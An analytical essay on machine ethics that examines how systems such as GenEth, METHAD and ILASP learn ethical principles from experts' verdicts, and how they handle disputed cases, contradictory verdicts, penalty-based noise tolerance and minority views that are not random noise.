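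*MedEthicEval* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical ethics, separates "priority dilemmas" from "equilibrium dilemmas". As the names suggest, one consideration should prevail in a priority dilemma, while the considerations in an equilibrium dilemma are closely balanced. A designer could divide cases similarly, train a principle on the priority dilemmas, and still keep a record of the others.

*MoReBench* (2025) evaluates reasoning, so it does not need a correct verdict for each scenario. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, such as which considerations an answer should mention. To test whether the criteria favored one side, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 30 scenarios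 could miss a small bias. This approach suits a program that has to explain a dilemma, but programs like GenEth could not learn from it directly because they need examples that specify the preferable action.

Some researchers look for disagreement on purpose. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) started with 3,272 dilemmas from an online forum and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses three language models as judges to exclude dilemmas with a near-consensus answer. Chandak and colleagues kept all the answers that 25 physicians gave to the study's 50 dilemmas. Neither option won more than 70 percent of the votes in 24 of the dilemmas. The median case was about as divided as an 18–7 vote by a standard measure of disagreement, and a unanimity rule would admit few of these cases.

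These researchers want to compare models with people or with each other, so disputed cases are useful to them. Someone training a machine to act still has to choose an answer, but a designer can record disagreement without treating either side as correct. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which also uses forum posts, gives each of its 22,451 dilemmas a consensus level from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (complete agreement).

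### How a principle handles the cases left out

Without such a record, a learner cannot distinguish a disputed case from one that nobody has considered, and its principle will usually produce a verdict on both. Suppose two ethicists disagree about the weaving driver in Case 2, and the designer leaves that case out. GenEth then has only the principle from Case 1, under which the car leaves the driver alone. One of the ethicists wanted this, so leaving out the case settles the dispute in her favor, although nobody decided that she was right.

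Excluding disputed cases also makes a system look more accurate. In the Ethical Turing Test, the match rate was 88 percent over all 28 dilemmas. If the Andersons had kept only the 17 unanimous dilemmas, it would have been 100 percent with the same principles. A test that uses only agreed cases can show how well a machine does on those cases, but the machine may meet many disputed ones.

### Whether the machine can abstain

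The Andersons can reply that they never wanted machines to decide disputed cases. To follow that rule, a machine has to recognize disputed cases, but GenEth's principle contains only lower bounds on duty differentials, which don't show whether a case is disputed. For MedEthEx, a designer could ask a panel about all 18 possible cases and list the disputed ones. After the six driving cases, however, the five duty differentials can take 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations. About half are mirror images of the others, which leaves some 9,100 comparisons, far too many to ask ethicists about one by one.

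METHAD partly addresses this problem. It scores each proposed treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favor), and Meier and colleagues suggest that the score can identify borderline cases that need more scrutiny. But a score near 0.5 shows only that the considerations balance in the program's calculation. In early tests, METHAD's scores for giving competent Jehovah's Witnesses blood transfusions against their will were between 0.3 and 0.6 higher than the recorded answers. Most ethicists agree that doctors must respect these patients' refusal, but if the recorded answer was 0, METHAD's scores would have made the case look borderline.

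Variation in a language model's answers is no better a guide to which cases divide experts. Chandak and colleagues put each of their 50 dilemmas to 12 models ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. How much a model's answers varied was almost unrelated to how much physicians disagreed (average correlation −0.005). A model told to abstain whenever its answers varied would therefore still answer many of the cases that divide physicians.

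It would probably work better to keep the disputed cases, mark them as disputed, and train the machine to recognize similar ones. Anderson and Anderson consider a similar approach, in which each part of a principle carries a degree of certainty, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind the training cases. The designer would then have to collect and store the cases that a strict consensus policy throws away.

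A machine that recognizes a disputed case still has to do something. If the car abstains, the driver stays in control, which is one of the two disputed actions. In the Andersons' medication dilemma, a robot must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses his medicine, and it cannot hand that decision to the overseer without notifying the overseer. Abstaining is more neutral when a program only gives advice, because a doctor can decide without it. Meier and colleagues do not intend METHAD to work unsupervised in the foreseeable future.

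Keeping machines out of contested domains would avoid some of these difficulties. In the Ethical Turing Test, the ethicists disagreed most about whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, and the Andersons consider this a less likely job for a machine because it is so ethically sensitive. They do not say how much disagreement should rule out a domain. Most domains probably contain both easy and disputed cases. Ethicists may all want a car to brake for a pedestrian but disagree about what it should do when the driver is weaving on an empty road, and the same car needs a policy for both.

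## Finding a contradiction and withdrawing or revising a verdict

Ethicists who agree about every case can still produce a contradictory case base, because a verdict that looks sensible on its own may conflict with others. GenEth therefore checks each new verdict against the ones it has stored. Under its rule, an action cannot be right in one case and wrong in another if both cases have the same ethically relevant features to the same degrees.

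This rule relies on *supervenience*, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one driver was wrong to speed and another was right, something else must distinguish them, such as a passenger who needed a hospital. Most moral philosophers accept the thesis, including many who disagree about most other things.

Supervenience concerns situations that are alike in every respect, whereas GenEth compares cases that have the same codes. Two drivers with the same codes may differ in age, sobriety or other ways. Opposite verdicts on them could mean that one verdict is mistaken or that the codes leave out something important, and supervenience does not show which.

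Anderson and Anderson concentrate on missing features and degrees, reasoning that if the original verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the ethicist has not yet entered. In a 2013 paper on GenEth, they also allow that a verdict may be wrong. When the program finds a contradiction, it prompts the user to change a verdict, add a feature or widen the range of degrees for an existing feature.

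The 2013 paper demonstrates this with four cases from the medication dilemma, where the robot either notifies an overseer or does not. GenEth found a problem with three of them.

| Case | Verdict | Problem | What the user changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient will be harmed without the medicine | Notify | None | Nothing |
| The medicine brings a small benefit | Do not notify | The preferable action does better on no duty | Added respect for autonomy |
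| The medicine brings a considerable benefit | Notify | Same values as the small benefit, opposite verdict | Widened the range for benefit |
| The benefit is small, and the patient does not respond at all | Notify | Same values as the small benefit, opposite verdict | Added interaction with the patient |

The user kept all four verdicts and changed the description every time. This was easy because the case descriptions already mentioned the size of the benefit and the patient's silence. The Andersons also knew from earlier research that harm, benefit and autonomy were the duties to look for in the first three cases. The demonstration shows that GenEth can help a user find missing features, but not how well it handles a mistaken verdict.

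GenEth prompts users for cases that contradict earlier ones, because resolving the contradiction can reveal a new feature. This is a sensible way to build a vocabulary of features, but a user who has learned to treat every contradiction as a sign of a missing feature may not look hard for a mistaken verdict.

### A general test for contradictions

The Andersons describe two checks. The first is for opposite verdicts on cases with the same features and degrees. The second is that the preferable action does better than the other on at least one duty. Neither GenEth paper gives a general test for whether a set of verdicts is contradictory, but one follows from the papers' definitions.

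Let x and y be the positive cases for two verdicts. The verdicts contradict each other if

xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ 0 for every duty i.

To see why, suppose the condition holds, so that every number in −y is at least as high as the corresponding number in x. A complete principle has to cover x, so it must contain an alternative whose lower bounds are no higher than the numbers in x. That alternative also covers −y, the negative case for the second verdict, which a consistent principle must not cover.

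Conversely, if no pair of verdicts meets the condition, and no verdict meets it when paired with itself, then a complete and consistent principle exists. One such principle has a separate alternative for each verdict, with the numbers in that verdict's positive case as the lower bounds. This principle covers every positive case. It could cover a negative case −y only if −y were at least as high as some positive case x in every number, which the test has ruled out. GenEth would look for a more general principle, but this one proves that the verdicts are compatible.

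Both of the Andersons' checks are special cases of the test. If two identical cases get opposite verdicts, their differentials add up to zero on every duty. A verdict paired with itself meets the condition if none of its differentials is above zero, meaning the preferable action does no better than the other on any duty.

The test takes little computation. A case base with 100 verdicts needs 5,050 comparisons: 4,950 between different verdicts and 100 of a verdict with itself. The Andersons' six driving cases pass it, as they should, because GenEth found a complete and consistent principle for them.

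The test catches some contradictions that a search for identical cases would miss. For example, cases that differ only in a feature shared by both actions become identical when GenEth subtracts one action's values from the other's. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* and a companion paper of the same year, Guarini (2013) studies how features combine in moral judgments. In the companion paper, Guarini suggests that planning may make a killing worse if the killer is robbing a bank, but less bad in a just war, where planning can keep the violence under control.

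Suppose a designer gives GenEth two comparisons between a planned killing and an unplanned one, the first in a robbery and the second in a war, with verdicts that the planned killing is worse in the robbery but better in the war. The war is equally present in both actions of the second comparison, so its differential is zero. If the actions in each comparison differ only in planning, the two tuples are exact opposites and no principle fits both, even though both verdicts may be right.

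### What the test assumes

Supervenience alone does not justify the general test, because the test can class verdicts as contradictory even when the cases plainly differ. The test also assumes that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. GenEth's principles build in this assumption because they contain only lower bounds.

Guarini calls a similar assumption a *contributory standard*. In the weaker version that he uses, a feature always contributes in the same direction, towards permissibility or impermissibility, but its weight can vary and other features can outweigh it. Killing, for instance, would always count against an action, even when self-defense justifies it.

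Some philosophers reject even this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny it. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, rejects all general standards, including contributory ones. He could accept that two identical situations need the same verdict and still object to the test, because a feature that counts for an action in one case might count against it in another.

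In another respect the test is very permissive. Consider three actions with the values (1, 1, -2), (-1, 2, -1) and (0, 0, 0). Suppose ethicists prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The positive cases are (2, -1, -1), (-1, 2, -1) and (-1, -1, 2). The sum of any two of these cases is above zero on two duties, so the verdicts pass the test and a complete and consistent principle exists. But under that principle, each of the three actions is worse than one of the others.

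Whether a set of verdicts is contradictory depends partly on the kind of principle the designer allows. Suppose experts judge one action preferable to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If the designer requires ethical preference to be transitive, the first action must be preferable to the third, so the three verdicts form a contradiction. Comparing them two at a time would not reveal it. The Andersons describe ethical preference as transitive and want to use principles to sort actions from best to worst, but their definition of a principle does not guarantee transitivity. The three verdicts would also contradict each other in a system that gives each duty a fixed weight and adds up the results. The Andersons rejected fixed weights because they had proved that such weights cannot capture the relationships they found between duties.

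### A driver who drifts further

Suppose that Ethicist A agrees with the Andersons' verdict on driving Case 2, in which a driver weaves on an empty road. She wants the car to take control, so the positive case is (0, 2, -2) for collision, staying in lane and autonomy. Ethicist B judges a case in which the driver is drifting much further out of his lane, and wants the car to leave him alone. If taking control scores 2 for staying in lane and leaving him alone scores -2, B's positive case is (0, -4, 2).

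No GenEth principle can fit both verdicts, even though A and B judged different cases. The sum of the two tuples is (0, -2, 0), which contains no number above zero. A's verdict means that staying in lane justifies overriding the driver when the drift is mild. The second driver drifts further and would lose no more autonomy, so the case for taking control is stronger.

If the ethicists had reversed their verdicts, leaving the mild drifter alone and taking control from the severe one, there would have been no contradiction. The positive cases for those verdicts are (0, -2, 2) and (0, 4, -2), which add up to (0, 2, 0). A principle can fit both by requiring a certain amount of drift before the car takes over.

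The designer can repair the contradiction between A and B in several ways:

- **Refuse the newcomer.** If A's verdict came first, the program rejects B's. Every principle that fits A's verdict also favors taking control from the severe drifter, so A has in effect decided both cases.
- **Drop the older verdict.** B's verdict replaces A's. Every principle that fits it also favors leaving the mild drifter alone, so now B has decided both cases.
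- **Remove as few verdicts as possible.** Removing either one is enough, so the rule gives no answer here.
- **Ask the ethicists again.** Either of them may change her mind, or explain how the two drivers differ.

One reason to keep the older verdict is that it may have survived many comparisons with other cases, and one reason to keep the newer one is that it may reflect better information. But neither policy depends on why the ethicists reached their verdicts. Courts have conventions for ranking precedents by date and authority, and *Rule based Classifier Models* includes an example that uses both, but ethicists have no comparable hierarchy of authority.

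### Removing the fewest verdicts

A *conflict graph* makes larger case bases easier to repair. Each verdict is a point, and a line joins any two verdicts that contradict each other. Every contradiction in GenEth's language involves either a pair of verdicts or a single implausible verdict that contradicts itself, so a designer can first remove the self-contradictory verdicts and then look for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal leaves no lines.

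Suppose that two more ethicists join the project. C thinks the car should leave the mild drifter alone, which gives the positive case (0, -2, 2). D thinks it should take control from the severe drifter, which gives (0, 4, -2). C disagrees with A about the mild drifter, and D disagrees with B about the severe one. Together with the contradiction between A and B, this makes three lines:

C — A — B — D

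Resolving the contradiction requires removing at least two verdicts, because no single verdict is involved in all three lines. Removing any one of three pairs would be enough.

| Verdicts removed | Verdicts kept | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C and D | Takes control from the severe drifter only |
| A and D | B and C | Leaves both drivers alone |
| B and C | A and D | Takes control from both drivers |

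Each of these repairs keeps half of the verdicts but leads to a different policy on the road. The designer therefore cannot choose between the policies by counting the verdicts removed.

The smallest repair can be wrong even when it is unique. Suppose A and B are the only ethicists, and A enters three cases of mild or moderate drift, all with the verdict to take control. B's single verdict contradicts all three, so the smallest repair is to remove it. But A's second and third cases resemble her first, so if she was wrong about the first, she was probably wrong about the others for the same reason. Counting removals makes more sense when mistakes are independent, as typing errors usually are, than when they come from one ethicist's general outlook.

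A designer could reduce this problem by grouping verdicts that rest on the same reason, or by giving each ethicist the same total weight. These changes require knowing who made each verdict and why, which a tuple of differentials does not contain.

### How the order of entry changes the result

A program that rejects new verdicts that contradict those it has already accepted can learn different principles from the same verdicts, depending on their order. If the four ethicists enter their verdicts in the order A, B, C, D, the program accepts A and D and rejects B and C, so the car takes control from both drivers. If the order is B, A, D, C, the program accepts only B and C, and the car leaves both drivers in control.

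The four verdicts can arrive in 24 orders. Nine of these lead the car to take control from both drivers, nine lead it to leave both alone, and six lead it to take control only from the severe drifter. The car's behavior would therefore depend on the order in which the verdicts arrived, even if none of the four ethicists changed their opinion.

When a program drops older verdicts, the result also depends on order, and the program can discard more than it needs to. If the order is D, C, A, B, the program first stores D's and C's verdicts, which are compatible. A's verdict then replaces C's. B's verdict contradicts both A's and D's, and replaces them. Only B's verdict remains, although C's is compatible with it, because the program has already deleted C's. The program could avoid this loss by archiving withdrawn verdicts and checking them again after each change.

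An algorithm that searches the whole graph for the smallest repair need not depend on the order in which the verdicts were entered. But when several repairs are equally small, the program may return the first one it finds. A designer can check for this by shuffling the verdicts and running the program several times. If the principle changes, the ethicists' verdicts were not enough to determine it.

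Shuffling the stored verdicts cannot remove the order effects described earlier, in which an ethicist's opinion depends on the case she has just read. If a project asks its ethicists about one case at a time and rejects new verdicts that contradict stored ones, the order of the cases may affect both the verdicts the ethicists give and which of those verdicts are kept.

### Asking the ethicists again

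GenEth leaves the decision to the user, who looks at the two cases again and either revises a verdict or finds a difference between the cases. This is slower than an automatic repair, but it is the only one of these policies that can reveal why the verdicts conflict. For example, A may have meant that the car should nudge the driver back into his lane, or B may have pressed the wrong button.

Seeing the cases side by side seems to help, as it did in *Fallible but improvable*. But the participants there were dealing with their own earlier answers, and A and B may be less willing to give way to each other.

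If the program shows the contradiction only to the person who entered the latest case, that person is more likely to do the revising, so the policy tends to favor older verdicts. It would be fairer to return to both ethicists. The designer could first ask each of them to judge her own case again without mentioning the conflict, which may catch slips and changes of mind, before showing them the two cases together.

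If both ethicists stand by their verdicts when asked again and cannot find a difference between the drivers, the contradiction remains. But the designer now has less reason to treat either verdict as a slip. Deleting one would now mean choosing between two considered opinions.

### When a new feature saves both verdicts

B might instead explain that a driver who moves that far out of his lane usually does so on purpose, perhaps to pull over. The designer could then add a duty to respect deliberate maneuvers. If B's preferred action does better on that duty by 2 and the duty does not arise in A's case, the sum of the two tuples becomes (0, -2, 0, 2). The last number is positive, so the contradiction is gone and the designer can keep both verdicts.

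Adding a duty can formally remove any contradiction in GenEth's language. Two verdicts contradict each other only if their values sum to zero or less on every duty, so one new duty on which they sum to more than zero is enough. A designer could remove every contradiction in a case base by adding the feature "whatever makes this action right" and marking it as present in every preferable action. The resulting principle would be complete and consistent but useless, because a car cannot detect that feature without first being told which action is right.

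Widening the range of an existing feature is almost as powerful. If at least one of the two preferable actions does better on some duty, a large enough increase in that differential will make the sum positive. Widening fails when neither action does better on any duty. In the medication example, the only duty in the second case was benefit, which favored notifying the overseer, so GenEth prompted the user for a new feature instead of a wider range.

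Adding a feature cannot create a new contradiction as long as the old numbers stay the same. Two tuples whose sum is above zero on one duty remain compatible however many duties the designer adds. A user who responds to every conflict by adding another feature will therefore always reach a consistent case base, whether or not the verdicts were right.

The new features also change what the machine does in other cases. After the user added interaction to the medication dilemma, GenEth learned that notifying the overseer is preferable whenever it scores at least 1 higher on interaction, regardless of harm, benefit or autonomy. One case about an unresponsive patient produced a rule that overrides every other duty. Further cases might narrow the rule, but the robot will follow it until somebody enters them.

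Interaction is nevertheless a reasonable feature. A robot can observe whether a patient answers, and silence could mean that he is unconscious. The deliberate maneuver is less certain, because the car would have to infer the driver's intention from something like his turn signal. There are several ways to check whether such a feature deserves its place:

- People who have not seen the verdicts should be able to tell whether the feature is present.
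- The ethicists should apply it to the earlier cases as well. GenEth encouraged this in the medication example by asking the user to reconsider the first case after autonomy had entered the vocabulary.
- The feature should help to predict verdicts on new cases, including cases that other ethicists judge.

No new feature can honestly reconcile A and C, who gave opposite verdicts on the same mildly drifting driver. If A points out that a passenger is frightened, that passenger is in C's case too, so both entries must include the passenger to the same degree and the tuples remain opposites. A new feature could reconcile them only if the two ethicists had imagined different drivers, because then they were not disagreeing about the same case.

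### Guarini's neural network

Guarini's work offers another way to find verdicts that may need revision. His *Moral Case Classifier* is a small neural network that labels an action as permissible or impermissible. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. A case may also include motives, such as revenge or self-defense, and consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

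Some of the cases are modelled on an argument in the philosopher Judith Thomson's 1971 article on abortion. Thomson imagined that someone kidnaps you and connects you to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. She argued that if you may walk away, a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape may have an abortion. Guarini trained the network to give opposite answers to these two kinds of case. It learned to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same reason as impermissible.

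He then examined how the network represented the cases in an internal layer of 24 units. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden that would have kept her in bed for nine months and invaded her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had been trained to. But in that layer, the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, by a measure that accounts for how spread out each group is.

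The network seems to weigh the same considerations differently at different stages. According to Guarini, freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the internal layer, but the reverse is true when the network produces its answer. A simple imbalance in the training data does not explain the result. Guarini checked and found four cases that combined killing with freedom from a burden and four that combined allowing to die with freedom from a burden.

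However, the network did not change its verdict. In these two papers, people do the reclassifying. Somebody who initially judges the violinist and the pregnancy differently comes to see them as similar and revises one of the judgments. Guarini suggests that another program could use the network's internal distances for such reasoning, but the classifier does not reason about its answers.

The similarity between abortion after rape and disconnecting the violinist doesn't show which verdict to change. A person could decide that the abortion is permissible, or that disconnecting the violinist is wrong. She could also keep both verdicts and say that killing is worse than allowing someone to die. Guarini regards that as coherent if she cites a difference that justifies treating the cases differently. The distances between cases are only a rough guide, since measuring them another way might pick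 out other cases, and Guarini knew of no empirical work on which measure matches human judgments of moral similarity.

GenEth's test would find no contradiction between the two original verdicts, as long as killing is one of the coded features. Suppose the duties are to preserve freedom, to preserve life and to avoid killing. Disconnecting the violinist does better on freedom and worse on life, so its positive case might be (2, -2, 0). If the pregnancy verdict is against abortion, its positive case might be (-2, 2, 2). The sum is (0, 0, 2), and only the duty to avoid killing keeps the verdicts compatible. Someone persuaded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter here would delete that duty. The sum would then be (0, 0), and she would have to revise one of her verdicts or find another difference between the cases.

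Guarini doubts that a program could settle such a question by reporting that one verdict makes the whole case base more coherent than the other. People would want to know which cases resemble the disputed one and why the apparent differences do not matter. They can examine only a limited number of cases at a time. For 100 cases, he counts a million possible statements of the form "this case is more similar to that one than to a third", far more than anyone could check for consistency by reflection. An ethicist deciding whether to withdraw a verdict can use a short list of the cases that conflict with it, with the reasons behind each one.

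## Learning a principle that tolerates some wrong verdicts

Asking the ethicists again does not always resolve a contradiction, and there may not be time to do so for a large case base. A designer can then let the program learn a principle that violates some of the recorded verdicts, but the program needs a way to choose which ones. The usual method is to give each candidate principle a *penalty* for every verdict it violates and another for its length, then choose the principle with the lowest total.

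### The price of a violated verdict

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs), a family of learners from Imperial College London, works this way. Its logical language can express defaults and exceptions, such as the rule that birds fly unless they are abnormal. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, gave it the task of finding the hypothesis H that minimizes

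|H| + the sum of the penalties of all examples that H does not cover

Here H is the principle, the examples are the verdicts, and |H| is the number of literals in H, the basic statements that make up its rules. If the objective ignored length, the program could satisfy almost any verdict by adding a special rule for it. Because the objective includes length, a special rule has to reduce the penalties by more than it adds to the length.

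Suppose a car takes control from a weaving driver unless a learned rule says to leave him alone. An ethicist judges that the car should leave a weaving driver alone if he is on a private track with no passengers. Other verdicts favor taking control on public roads, and on private tracks when there is a passenger, so an exception needs both conditions. The exception carries a penalty of 3, one for the literal in its conclusion and one for the literal in each condition. Each verdict that the learned rules contradict carries a penalty of 2.

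The penalty for violating this verdict is 2, which is less than the penalty for adding the exception, so the program treats the verdict as noise. If a second ethicist reaches the same verdict about a similar driver on another track, the penalty for violating both is 4, so the program adds the exception. The car then behaves differently for every driver who is alone on a private track.

An exception cannot help if ethicists disagree about identical facts. Suppose five ethicists judge the same driver on the private track, and three of them want the car to take control. Taking control violates two verdicts, for a total penalty of 4. Leaving him alone violates three and also needs the exception, for a total of 9, so the learned principle follows the majority.

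| Verdicts on drivers alone on a private track | Cost without the exception | Cost with the exception | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for leaving him alone | 2 | 3 | Takes control |
| Two for leaving him alone, in similar cases | 4 | 3 | Leaves him alone |
| Same driver: 2 for leaving him alone, 3 for taking control | 4 | 3 + 6 = 9 | Takes control |
| Same driver: 3 for leaving him alone, 2 for taking control | 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Takes control |
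| Same driver: 4 for leaving him alone, 1 for taking control | 8 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Leaves him alone |

In the fourth row, the majority loses because its one-vote lead reduces the penalty by only 2, while the rule needed to follow it adds 3. The majority is certain to win only when both answers need equally long principles. Otherwise, the learner favors whichever side already agrees with the default.

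The penalty the designer chooses therefore affects how many ethicists it takes to change the principle. A single verdict is enough to add the exception if the penalty is 4, but it takes four verdicts if the penalty is 1.

The penalty can also be infinite. According to the ILASP manual page *Noisy Examples*, the learned program must cover any example that has no stated penalty, so a designer who states no penalties gets a learner as strict as GenEth. A designer can also use both kinds of penalty, for example infinite for unanimous verdicts and finite for disputed ones.

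### Penalties as weights on judges and cases

Unequal penalties give some verdicts more influence than others. An ethicist whose verdicts each carry a penalty of 6 has as much influence as three colleagues whose verdicts each carry a penalty of 2. Repeating a verdict also increases its influence, because ILASP applies the penalty separately to each copy of an example, so a verdict entered twice by accident counts twice.

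Law and colleagues used weights to protect rare cases. They trained ILASP3 to recognize when people in a video start or stop meeting. Only 22 of the 24,530 moments in the data contained such a change. The researchers gave each of the 22 a penalty of 100, because with equal penalties the program would probably have treated them all as noise and learned nothing. A case base about medication could have the same problem if nearly all of its cases are routine and a few are emergencies. To set the weights, the designer has to know beforehand which rare cases matter.

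Probability theory offers a less arbitrary way to set penalties. Suppose that each verdict has the same independent chance e of being wrong. If a principle violates k of n verdicts, the probability of those verdicts, assuming that the principle is correct, is

eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Taking the negative logarithm to base 2 turns this into a cost in bits:

n log₂(1/(1 − e)) + k log₂((1 − e)/e)

The first part is the same for every principle, so only the second part affects the choice. Each violated verdict adds a penalty of log₂((1 − e)/e) bits, where e is the fraction of verdicts that ethicists get wrong. The penalty is 4.2 if ethicists are wrong 5 percent of the time, 3.2 at 10 percent, 2 at 20 percent, 1.2 at 30 percent, and zero at 50 percent. If a literal takes about one bit, the penalty of 2 in the driving example suits ethicists who are wrong 20 percent of the time.

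This is a reason to weight judges differently, since a principle should incur a higher penalty for contradicting an ethicist who is wrong less often. Such weighting requires an estimate of each judge's reliability, which is hard to get when nobody knows the correct verdicts.

### How ILASP3 performed with noisy examples

Law and colleagues tested ILASP3 on several problems in which they controlled the number of errors. In one, the program had to learn what makes a graph Hamiltonian, which means that a route along its lines can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. They generated up to 200 small graphs, mislabeled 5, 10 or 20 percent of them at random, and used 1,000 new graphs to test what the program had learned. They repeated each experiment 50 times. Average accuracy was well over 90 percent even with 20 percent of the labels wrong, although the program needed more examples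 as errors increased.

Another experiment was closer to machine ethics because it used comparisons between two options. The researchers invented a traveler's preferences, such as avoiding walks through high-crime areas, and generated up to 200 comparisons between journeys. ILASP3 again averaged more than 90 percent accuracy when 20 percent of the comparisons were wrong. With 40 percent wrong and up to 100 comparisons, it averaged just under 80 percent.

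These results show that the method can work when the errors are random and the program's language can express the correct answer. Ethicists' verdicts may not meet either condition.

The researchers also tested ILASP3 on real preferences from an existing dataset, in which 60 people had compared every pair of ten cars. Some people's preferences were circular. ILASP3 correctly predicted 88 percent of the comparisons that the researchers withheld. Some of those were easy to infer, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. When the researchers withheld every comparison involving a particular car, accuracy was still 86 percent. But the program learned a separate set of preferences for each person, so it did not have to reconcile preferences that differed between people.

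In a final set of tests, the share of wrong labels rose as high as 90 percent. On most problems, ILASP3 made few errors until about half the labels were wrong, after which it was wrong almost every time. When the correct rule was "less than", it learned "greater than or equal to". Law and colleagues regard this as correct behavior, since a program given mostly reversed labels cannot detect the reversal.

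### Newer noise-tolerant learners

ILASP is not the only system that takes this approach. *Minimum description length* is the general idea that the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the hypothesis and its exceptions. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, built a learner called MaxSynth on this idea. It minimizes

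number of literals + false positives + false negatives

A false positive is a negative example that the hypothesis covers, and a false negative is a positive example that it fails to cover. Minimizing the hypothesis's length plus the number of these errors is equivalent to using ILASP's objective with every penalty set to 1, although a designer can weight length and each type of error separately.

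MaxSynth generates small sets of rules, tests them on the examples, and keeps the promising ones even if they misclassify some examples. It then uses a solver to find the combination with the lowest total penalty. Unlike some older systems, it doesn't need the user to specify how much noise the data contains. Hocquette and colleagues report that it can handle 30 percent noise.

GenEth derives a positive and a negative case from every verdict. Under this cost function, a principle that reverses a verdict would therefore make two errors, because it misses the positive case and covers the negative one, while a principle that covers neither would make only one. If five ethicists split 3–2 on the same case, siding with the majority makes four errors, siding with the minority makes six, and giving no answer makes five. If siding with the majority would also add more than one literal to the principle,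 giving no answer minimizes the function. That could suit a program that advises doctors, but not a self-driving car, which has to act.

*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that includes an explicit estimate of how often examples are wrong. The researchers compared it with MaxSynth's cost function on 30 datasets with 10 to 50 percent random noise added, and found no significant difference in accuracy. These percentages overstate the number of errors because the selected examples were given random labels. If both labels were equally likely, about half of those labels were still right, so "50 percent noise" meant that about a quarter of all labels were wrong.

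Their method was significantly more accurate at all eight training set sizes tested, from one example to 500. The largest gain, 6.8 percentage points, came with a single example, and performance on small training sets matters in machine ethics. However, the user has to supply the expected error rate, so a designer would have to estimate how often ethicists are wrong before seeing whether they disagree. In the noisy tests, the researchers' setting implied roughly one error in 5,000 examples, which they suspect was too optimistic.

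No cost function is best for every problem. Hocquette and Cropper (2026) compared seven of them on more than 1,000 tasks in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*. Minimizing description length and minimizing training errors did best overall, but the ranking varied greatly between types of task. Shorter hypotheses were not always more accurate on new examples.

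*Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) uses FastLAS2, a learner that also handles noise by attaching penalties to examples. *ANDRE* (2026) instead adjusts its rules gradually, as a neural network adjusts its weights, and reports good results with moderate label noise.

### Random, systematic and adversarial errors

All of these learners can tolerate errors, but how well they do so depends on the kind of error. Errors are *random* if every verdict has the same chance of being wrong, as with typing mistakes. They are *systematic* if they are more common in some types of case than in others, and *adversarial* if someone chooses them to mislead the learner.

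The standard guarantees for random errors require an error rate below one half. To see why, suppose that each verdict is wrong with probability e and that a principle gives the wrong answer in a share d of cases. The principle disagrees with a recorded verdict when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − d)e + d(1 − e) = e + (1 − 2e)d

If e is below one half, the expected disagreement is lowest when d is zero, so with enough cases the correct principle fits the verdicts best. With e at 20 percent, the correct principle disagrees with 20 percent of the verdicts, and a principle that is wrong in a tenth of cases disagrees with 26 percent. With e at 40 percent, the figures are 40 and 42 percent, so the learner needs many more cases to distinguish the two principles. If e is above one half, the correct principle fits worst, which is why ILASP3 learned the opposite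 of "less than".

The guarantees also require the errors to be unrelated to the content of the case. Suppose a misleading description makes 70 percent of verdicts wrong in a tenth of cases, and 5 percent are wrong elsewhere. The overall error rate is only 11.5 percent, but most verdicts in that tenth are wrong, so the best-fitting principle is wrong there too. Collecting more verdicts with the same description strengthens the mistake. Error rates can vary somewhat between types of case without causing this problem, as long as errors remain a minority in each type.

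Repeated errors can also look like independent evidence. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes this problem in a simulated agent that receives unreliable labels about its surroundings. If the agent stays in one place and keeps getting the same label, it treats each repetition as new evidence and becomes too confident. Similarly, five ethicists who read the same slanted description provide less evidence than five who read different descriptions.

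Adversarial errors are the hardest to tolerate. In the driving example, suppose someone wants cars to leave drivers alone on private tracks. If no honest ethicist has judged such a case, two false verdicts are enough to add the exception, however many honest verdicts the case base contains on other cases. If honest verdicts on private tracks exist, the adversary can add an equal number of opposite ones, and the learner then cannot identify the honest half from the verdicts alone.

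### Why a minority moral view is not random noise

Ethicists who hold a minority view usually disagree with the majority on the same kinds of cases. Suppose 30 percent of ethicists think a driver's autonomy always outweighs staying in lane, so they want the car to leave every weaving driver alone. They agree with everyone else about preventing collisions. A fifth of the cases in the case base involve weaving drivers, and each case has one verdict, from an ethicist chosen at random.

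About 6 percent of verdicts across the case base conflict with the majority's principle. All of them fall in one-fifth of the cases, where the rate of dissent is 30 percent. A designer who saw only the overall figure could mistake this pattern for occasional slips by careful ethicists. The guarantee for random errors does not apply, because whether a verdict departs from the majority's principle depends on what the case is about.

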